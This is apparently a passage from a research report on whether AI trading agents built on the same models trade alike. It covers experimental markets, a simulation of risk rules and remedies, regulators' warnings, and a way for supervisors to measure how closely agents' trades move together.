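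Variation in wealth is only an indirect measure of how alike the traders were. Traders in the experiment by Henning and colleagues could buy only from each other, so every purchase required another trader to sell. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, the market maker took the other side, so all the models could sell at once. Unlike most real shares, the asset in the Henning experiment had a value that anyone could calculate from the instructions, and the models' training text may have described similar experiments.

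Mixing the models did not reliably prevent bubbles. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four copies of each of the six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but the third had a clear bubble. The mean squared error for the mixed markets was 5.9, lower than the average of the six single-model results but higher than four of them. For this task, 20 copies of a good model produced a more stable market than a mixed group that included weak models.

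### Which kinds of variety help

The kind of variety that protects a market also depends on why its traders are similar. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) used real returns on 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022 to simulate AI agents that manage savings for many clients. Each agent forms a view of every share, chooses a portfolio, applies automatic risk rules and trades. One common rule sells shares when prices become more volatile. Another halves a client's holdings after a 15% loss.

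One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and two randomly chosen users had a 66% chance of using the same company's chatbot. Kohli assumed that 40% of the variation in agents' views came from clients' own circumstances. For the correlation between different companies' models, the simulation borrowed the figure of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. Two random clients' agents then have views with a correlation of

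0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

The clients' views average out only about as well as those of two independent investors, no matter how many clients there are. If clients were spread evenly over a very large number of companies, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to about 3.5.

It would be natural to expect more companies to make the market at least a little safer. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When agents managed 5% of the market, this was about 1.4%. Several changes to the agents had these effects on it, with 95% confidence intervals:

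| Change | Effect on the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI companies | 0% (±5) |
| Clients' circumstances account for 80% of the variation in views | +6% (±3) |
| A large amount of random noise in each agent's view | +12% (±4) |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| Spread orders, varied settings and a limit on trading in stressed markets | −63% (±4) |

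More companies did not help, because the agents' views mostly moved money from one share to another. If many agents prefer the same company, its price rises while others fall, but the market as a whole barely moves. The risk rules, by contrast, made agents sell everything at the same time. When Kohli added private randomness to the agents' views, it caused a great deal of pointless trading and cost clients up to 2.3% a year, without making the risk rules any less synchronised.

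Varying the settings of those rules did not detectably harm clients. Many settings are about equally good for any one client, so agents can use different settings and still be near-optimal. A platform that gives every client the same setting makes agents more alike than optimisation requires.

The best remedy also depended on the selling rule. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varying the settings reduced the fall by 65%, compared with 19% for spreading out orders. When every agent sold after a loss, spreading out orders reduced the fall by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients already reached the 15% loss at different times because they held different amounts of shares.

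Having several AI companies did help when one of them failed. Kohli gave one company's agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. The agents pushed the market down by 1.05% when their company served 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal companies. When every company's agents received the same false view, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, however many companies there were. This matches the experiment with false commentary, where the traders' shared source of information caused the harm.

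The agents in Kohli's simulation follow formulas rather than running language models, and the result depends on those formulas. Kohli assumed that half of the agents sell when volatility rises and that 30% sell after a loss. These risk rules would matter less if few real agents used them, and the agents' views would matter more if models often told clients to sell all their shares at once. The simulation takes the correlation between models from Ross and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

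### Evidence from real markets

Identical trading rules have contributed to trouble in real markets. Kohli writes that in October 1987, investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion in funds that followed formulas for selling as prices fell, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling. Those formulas were simple, so the episode shows the danger of synchronised rules but provides no evidence about the effect of greater capability.

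AI agents now trade real money. Wang and Saxena cite more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts that the American broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026. There is still very little evidence on whether such agents trade alike. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (February 2026) warned that agents with the same base model or tools may fail together, but found that evidence of this in deployed systems "remains limited". In October, Kohli wrote that data on agents' trading did not yet exist at scale. A survey of the field, *Agentic Trading* (2026), calls the risk of similar agents all selling at once "mechanistically plausible", which is a judgement about how markets work rather than evidence that this has happened.

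Financial authorities have become more concerned during 2026. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). By October, the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In November, its Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists heavy reliance on a few outside providers among the risks of AI. These sources describe possible risks and do not measure how closely agents' trades move together.

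Supervisors could measure this correlation without seeing individual clients' trades. Kohli's method rescales each agent's daily net trade to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, then adds the trades up. For 1,000 independent agents, the sum has a variance of 1,000. With an average correlation of 0.1 between agents, the variance is 100,900, so even weak correlation would stand out. To find out why the trades were correlated, supervisors would also need to know which model and rules produced each order and what information the agent had. The agents might have run the same model, followed the same risk rule, read the same news or each found the best trade.
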